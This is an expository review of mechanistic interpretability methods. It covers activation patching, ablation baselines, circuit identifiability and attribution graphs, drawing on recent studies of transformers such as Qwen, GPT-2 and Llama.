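Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained small transformers on documents with conflicting statements. For example, a document might contain three statements that a box is red, then one that it is blue, and end with a question about the box's colour. The real documents used arbitrary tokens and contained many other statements. The correct answer is always the most recent value. In training, this was also always the rarest value, so a model could answer every training question correctly by choosing either the most recent value or the rarest one.

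To separate the rules, Liao and Liang edited test documents:

| Document | Statements about the box | Most recent value | Rarest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | red, red, red, blue | blue | blue |
| Edited | red, blue, blue, blue | blue | red |

They measured how often the edit made "red" more probable relative to "blue". A model that always prefers rare values would score near 100%, and one that prefers repeated values near 0%. A model that uses only recency should show no consistent change, so it would score around 50%.

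They trained 75 models, using 25 settings with three random seeds each. All 75 answered at least 99.9% of ordinary test questions correctly. But in one setting, three models that differed only in random seed scored 10%, 48% and 98% on the edited documents. In 13 of the 25 settings, the scores differed by more than 30 points. Further training also raised one model's score on the edited documents from 23% to 94%, even though it already answered every ordinary test question correctly.

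Training can't determine which of two rules a model learns if both give the right answer on every document. It did affect when the models learned to look up the box. At first, many copied the value at a fixed distance from the end. When the old value appeared three times, they stopped doing this after an average of 4,220 to 6,100 training steps, depending on the seed, compared with 740 to 1,180 steps when it appeared eight times.

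The scores count the direction of each change but not its size, so they may exaggerate the differences between models. In another setting, the typical change was only about a tenth of a nat, too small to alter a confident answer. The edit also tests the model from outside, so it doesn't identify the components involved. Still, the experiment suggests one reason separately trained models might handle the order of conflicting demonstrations differently. If recency and other cues usually agree in ordinary text, chance may determine which cue a model relies on.

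### A pattern that the model may not use

Looking inside the model doesn't always settle the question either. In 2025, Park and colleagues arranged 16 words in a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid, such as "apple bird milk sand", but never showed it the grid. The model learned to predict neighbouring words. When they averaged the model's vectors for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the 16 points formed the grid. Park and colleagues concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to match the grid, and that this allowed it to do the task.

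An induction circuit could do the same task without a grid. It predicts words that have followed the current word before, and here those are always its neighbours. The grid could be a by-product of the heads that copy information from the previous token. Because the previous word is always a neighbour, the average vector for word $i$ becomes roughly

$$\bar{x}_i \approx x_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} x_j$$

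where $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. Neighbouring words then have more similar vectors. A single mixing step of this kind turned 16 random vectors into a recognisable grid.

Other researchers tested this explanation by removing attention heads. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, the model did much worse, but the grid remained. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, the grid broke down, and accuracy no longer improved as the sequence got longer. The grid alone is therefore not enough for good performance, which counts against Park and colleagues' interpretation. But the simpler explanation doesn't account for why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the start of the sequence.

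### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Researchers often assign an attention head a role because removing it hurts performance on a task and a probe can identify the task from its output. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, added two tests. The first restores the head's normal output after its removal to see whether performance recovers. The second inserts that output into a different prompt to see whether this transfers the operation.

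Quirke's main example comes from a Qwen2.5 model that adds and subtracts clock times. Removing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.88 nats, compared with at most 0.49 on other tasks. Restoring the most important head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. Probes could also recover information about the task from the selected heads.

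Quirke then took this head's output from an addition prompt and inserted it into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21 nats. In a control where both prompts required the same operation, the rise was 1.34 nats, so the head's output must have carried something more general about the prompt. Without the control, the first result would have looked like good evidence for an "addition head".

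Quirke tested eight heads and groups of heads that had passed the restoration test at the prompt's tokens, and none clearly carried an operation into another prompt. To check that the method could detect a transfer, Quirke added to the residual stream a vector known to represent a task. The vector raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The subtraction prompts used to test the heads were also explicit, so the method might have missed a real transfer, and the result is weak evidence that no such head exists.

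Part of Gao and Gao's account passes a comparable test. Changing the class of one demonstration's sentence shifted the margin by 2.87 nats. Inserting the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 from the changed prompt into the original reproduced 2.35 nats of that shift. When the replacement sentence had the same class, inserting activations moved the margin by at most 0.06 nats, so the keys carry the sentence's class from one prompt to the other.

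### How the baseline can decide the result

Some patching experiments succeed whatever the model has learned. Gao and Gao swapped the two labels in a prompt, then copied all the keys and values at the label tokens, in every layer, from the swapped prompt into the original. This reproduced the full shift in the answer. But it must do so in any transformer, even one with random weights, because the two prompts differ only at the label tokens, which can influence other tokens only through their keys and values. Only replacements limited to certain layers or heads provide evidence about the circuit.

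The result also depends on what value replaces a head's output. To test whether their circuit was sufficient, Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads and the late feed-forward networks at the last token, and replaced the output of every other head there, at first with that head's average output over ordinary text. With labels such as "quil", the margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79 nats. It fell to −0.83 when they kept a random set of heads of the same size and to −0.82 when they kept no heads, so the named heads seemed no better than random ones.

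Ordinary text was a poor baseline because these averages were far from what the heads produce on prompts with demonstrations. Replacing about a thousand outputs with them put the residual stream in a state that the later layers had probably never processed. Gao and Gao therefore took the replacement outputs from other prompts of the same kind with the same pair of labels. They also added twelve heads that they had missed. These are the margins in nats:

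| Heads kept at the last token | Labels such as "quil" | Labels "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about the same size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |

Gao and Gao describe this as keeping about 60% of the margin, which is right for the rare-word labels (59%), but the figure for "foo" and "bar" is 49%. Because of the twelve extra heads, the baseline was not the only change between the two tests. Still, the named heads now clearly outperformed the random ones.

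Even a small mistake in the baseline can reverse the conclusion. In an earlier version, Gao and Gao took the replacement outputs from the next prompt in their file, which had the same sentences but a different pair of labels. With "foo" and "bar", the 79 heads then appeared to do 0.49 nats better than the whole model, but they did 0.28 nats worse with the correct baseline.

Gao and Gao later expanded the circuit to 189 heads, and its margin exceeded the whole model's by 1.26 nats for rare-word labels and 0.89 nats for "foo" and "bar". They call the circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, but it leaves out heads that normally lower the margin. Its margin is more than double the model's, so it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour. The test also left all heads active at every token before the last, so it doesn't show that the named heads are enough to store the classes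 at those earlier tokens.

### Why removing one head may show nothing

Removing twenty of Gao and Gao's reader heads lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, but removing any one lowered it by at most 0.09. When many heads each add a little to the answer, no single head is necessary.

Heads can also compensate for each other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on GPT-2 that found backup heads, which do little until a researcher removes the heads that normally do the job. The effects of removing heads one at a time therefore don't always add up to the effect of removing them together. When Gao and Gao removed the heads in layers 22 and 23 that they had not yet named, the margin for rare-word labels fell by 0.36 nats. The effects of removing the same heads one at a time added up to a fall of only 0.01 nats. For some heads, removal improved the answer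 only when the others were still in place.

### How the measure can decide the result

An intervention can look successful by one measure and harmful by another. Suppose it raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20% and that of a wrong answer from 20% to 60%. The log-probability of the correct answer rises by 0.69 nats, but its margin over that of the wrong answer falls from −0.69 to −1.10 nats, and the model still gives the wrong answer.

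This difference matters in practice. In one of Quirke's experiments, an intervention raised the log-probability of the intended answer by 0.22 nats but didn't change which answer came first on difficult prompts. Dura and colleagues used two measures in their study of written steps. One compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with those it has after writing the steps. The other measures how much of the margin the intervention recovers:

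$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{direct}}}{M_{\text{steps}} - M_{\text{direct}}}$$

where $M$ is the correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor, measured before the softmax. An intervention could make the probabilities more similar overall, for example by making number tokens more likely, without recovering any of the margin.

A circuit's score also depends on which connections a researcher leaves in place during the test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) compares two common ways of scoring a circuit. One keeps only the connections that the search selected. The other keeps every outgoing connection of each component that has at least one selected connection. The second method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can seem to explain a task because the test includes connections outside the circuit.

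### Is there only one correct circuit?

A circuit that passes its test may not be the only one that would. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether circuit explanations are identifiable. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways.

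The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation to every neuron in the circuit. Larger networks allowed more interpretations, while training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. These networks are far simpler than language models, so we can't infer from these counts how many circuits a language model would have.

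Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both always ranked the correct name above the other, but the circuits shared only 96 connections.

This shows that more than one circuit can pass the test, but not that GPT-2 normally uses both. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller circuit and kept everything else, accuracy was 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's connections were still in place. The 96 that were removed may have been essential, or the rest of the network may have interfered. The search tested circuits with all other connections set to zero, so it may have put together a subnetwork that can do the task but that the model doesn't normally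 rely on.

Circuits that look different can also do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models copy sequences of common or rare tokens, and ran an automatic search for circuits in each case. The circuits for common and rare tokens differed, as if the models had separate mechanisms for them. But connections found with one kind of token also helped in copying other kinds. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of circuit performance. As a check, the researchers also trained small models to follow two separate rules, and their method detected the difference.

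The differences between circuits might therefore come mostly from the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as a product of both the model and the method used to find it, and notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain the result is. According to Liao and Liang, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) shows that conclusions about circuits can change when researchers make different but equally defensible choices in their analysis.

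A more serious problem for explaining prompt effects is that the circuit might really change with the prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that rephrasing prompts changes the circuit because different templates tend to activate different circuits. If so, a circuit found with one arrangement of a prompt may not explain the model's behavior with another. Researchers can test this by checking whether the circuit found with each arrangement also works on the other, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with common and rare tokens.

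### The cost of explaining long outputs

An attribution graph, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2025, shows how a model arrives at one token on one prompt. It relies on a replacement model, in which features that are easier to interpret stand in for the feed-forward networks. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, give the weight of a connection from feature $s$ to feature or output $t$ as

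$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is its linear influence on $t$ for this prompt. A feature with an activation of 2 and an influence of 0.5 contributes 1. The graph is only as accurate as the replacement model, and someone still has to work out what the features represent.

A model makes 200 predictions to write a 200-token chain of thought, so a full account would need 200 graphs and the links between them. Shen and colleagues consider this too much computation for long chains. They select a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed, and trace only the connections from these tokens. This makes the graphs smaller, but they can't show information that the model takes from any other token.

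Activation patching has a similar problem. Dura and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to test all the attention heads at one token, in a model with only half a billion parameters. At that rate, a chain of 200 tokens takes about 100 minutes, and one of 10,000 tokens takes more than three days. Those times are for patching one head at a time, and patching single heads had no meaningful effect in their study. The model has 336 heads, so testing all 56,280 pairs would take over 80 minutes per token. Researchers therefore have to choose which groups of heads to test, and they may miss combinations that matter.

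### Results that hold up across models

These problems don't make circuit research hopeless. Most of them came to light because researchers added a control or tried a different baseline, and some results have survived such checks. Gao and Gao repeated one of their main tests in three separately trained models. They changed the class of one demonstration's sentence and measured how much of the effect passed through twenty reader heads. The table shows the changes in margin, in nats, with rare-word labels:

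| Model | Whole effect | Through twenty readers | Through sixteen random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −1.80 | −1.08 | Not given |
| SmolLM3-3B | −2.05 | −2.16 | −0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.92 | −0.86 | −0.16 |

The readers carry between 45% and all of the effect, depending on the model. Other parts of the circuit are less consistent. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels weakened the repeat signal in all three models. If that signal helps the model answer, the margin should fall too. The margin fell in Qwen and Llama but rose by 0.90 nats in SmolLM3, perhaps because these heads also carry other information.

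Gao and Gao also wrote down predictions before collecting the data. In one experiment, they swapped meaningful labels, so that sentences about animals had the label "food". They predicted that larger Qwen3 models would follow these labels more readily. The margin rose with size, from −0.03 nats in the smallest model to 1.05 in the largest. Earlier research had already found this pattern in other models, so the prediction was fairly safe.

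Several more specific predictions failed. Gao and Gao expected that no more than ten additional heads in the last eight layers of Qwen3-4B would matter for meaningful labels, but found 37. They expected instruction tuning to strengthen only the influence of the labels' meaning, but the influence of the demonstrations grew just as much. They predicted that removing seven particular heads would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. The circuit seems more useful for predicting which kinds of component matter than for predicting how many there are or how large their effects will be.

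### What an explanation of a prompt effect should achieve

The standard from Sharkey and colleagues, that understanding a network should help to predict its behaviour, can be made more precise for prompt effects. For example order, let $\Delta_k$ be the measured change in margin when a researcher shuffles the demonstrations of prompt $k$, and $\hat\Delta_k$ the change predicted without running the model on the new order. A simple score is

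$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (\Delta_k - \hat\Delta_k)^2}{\sum_k \Delta_k^2}$$

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting no change on every prompt, even if the changes average out to zero. An explanation that is right only about the average therefore gets no credit for explaining why individual answers change. The prompts should include formats and numbers of demonstrations that the researcher did not use to develop the explanation.

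An explanation of chain of thought should predict which problems a model will solve only with written steps, and which changes to those steps will alter its answer. It should also predict more accurately than simple rules, such as expecting written steps to help whenever a problem involves calculation.

Showing that a proposed mechanism produces the effect takes more than good predictions. Changing the mechanism should change the effect by about the predicted amount, while changing comparable random components should not. The result should also hold with more than one reasonable baseline and measure. If a rival explanation predicts the same result, the researcher needs a case where the two explanations predict different results. Liao and Liang's edited documents provided such a case for recency and rarity.

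The explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. Méloux and colleagues point out that several circuits can be equally useful for predicting or controlling a model. If two circuits lead to different predictions about a new prompt, researchers can run an experiment to choose between them, and if their predictions never differ, the choice doesn't matter for explaining the prompt effect.

How widely researchers need to test an explanation depends on the kind of explanation. One based on a feature of the architecture should hold in every model with that feature. One based on training data should hold across several training runs with different random seeds, because the result of a single run could be due to chance rather than the data. A circuit found in one model is evidence only about that model until someone finds it in others.
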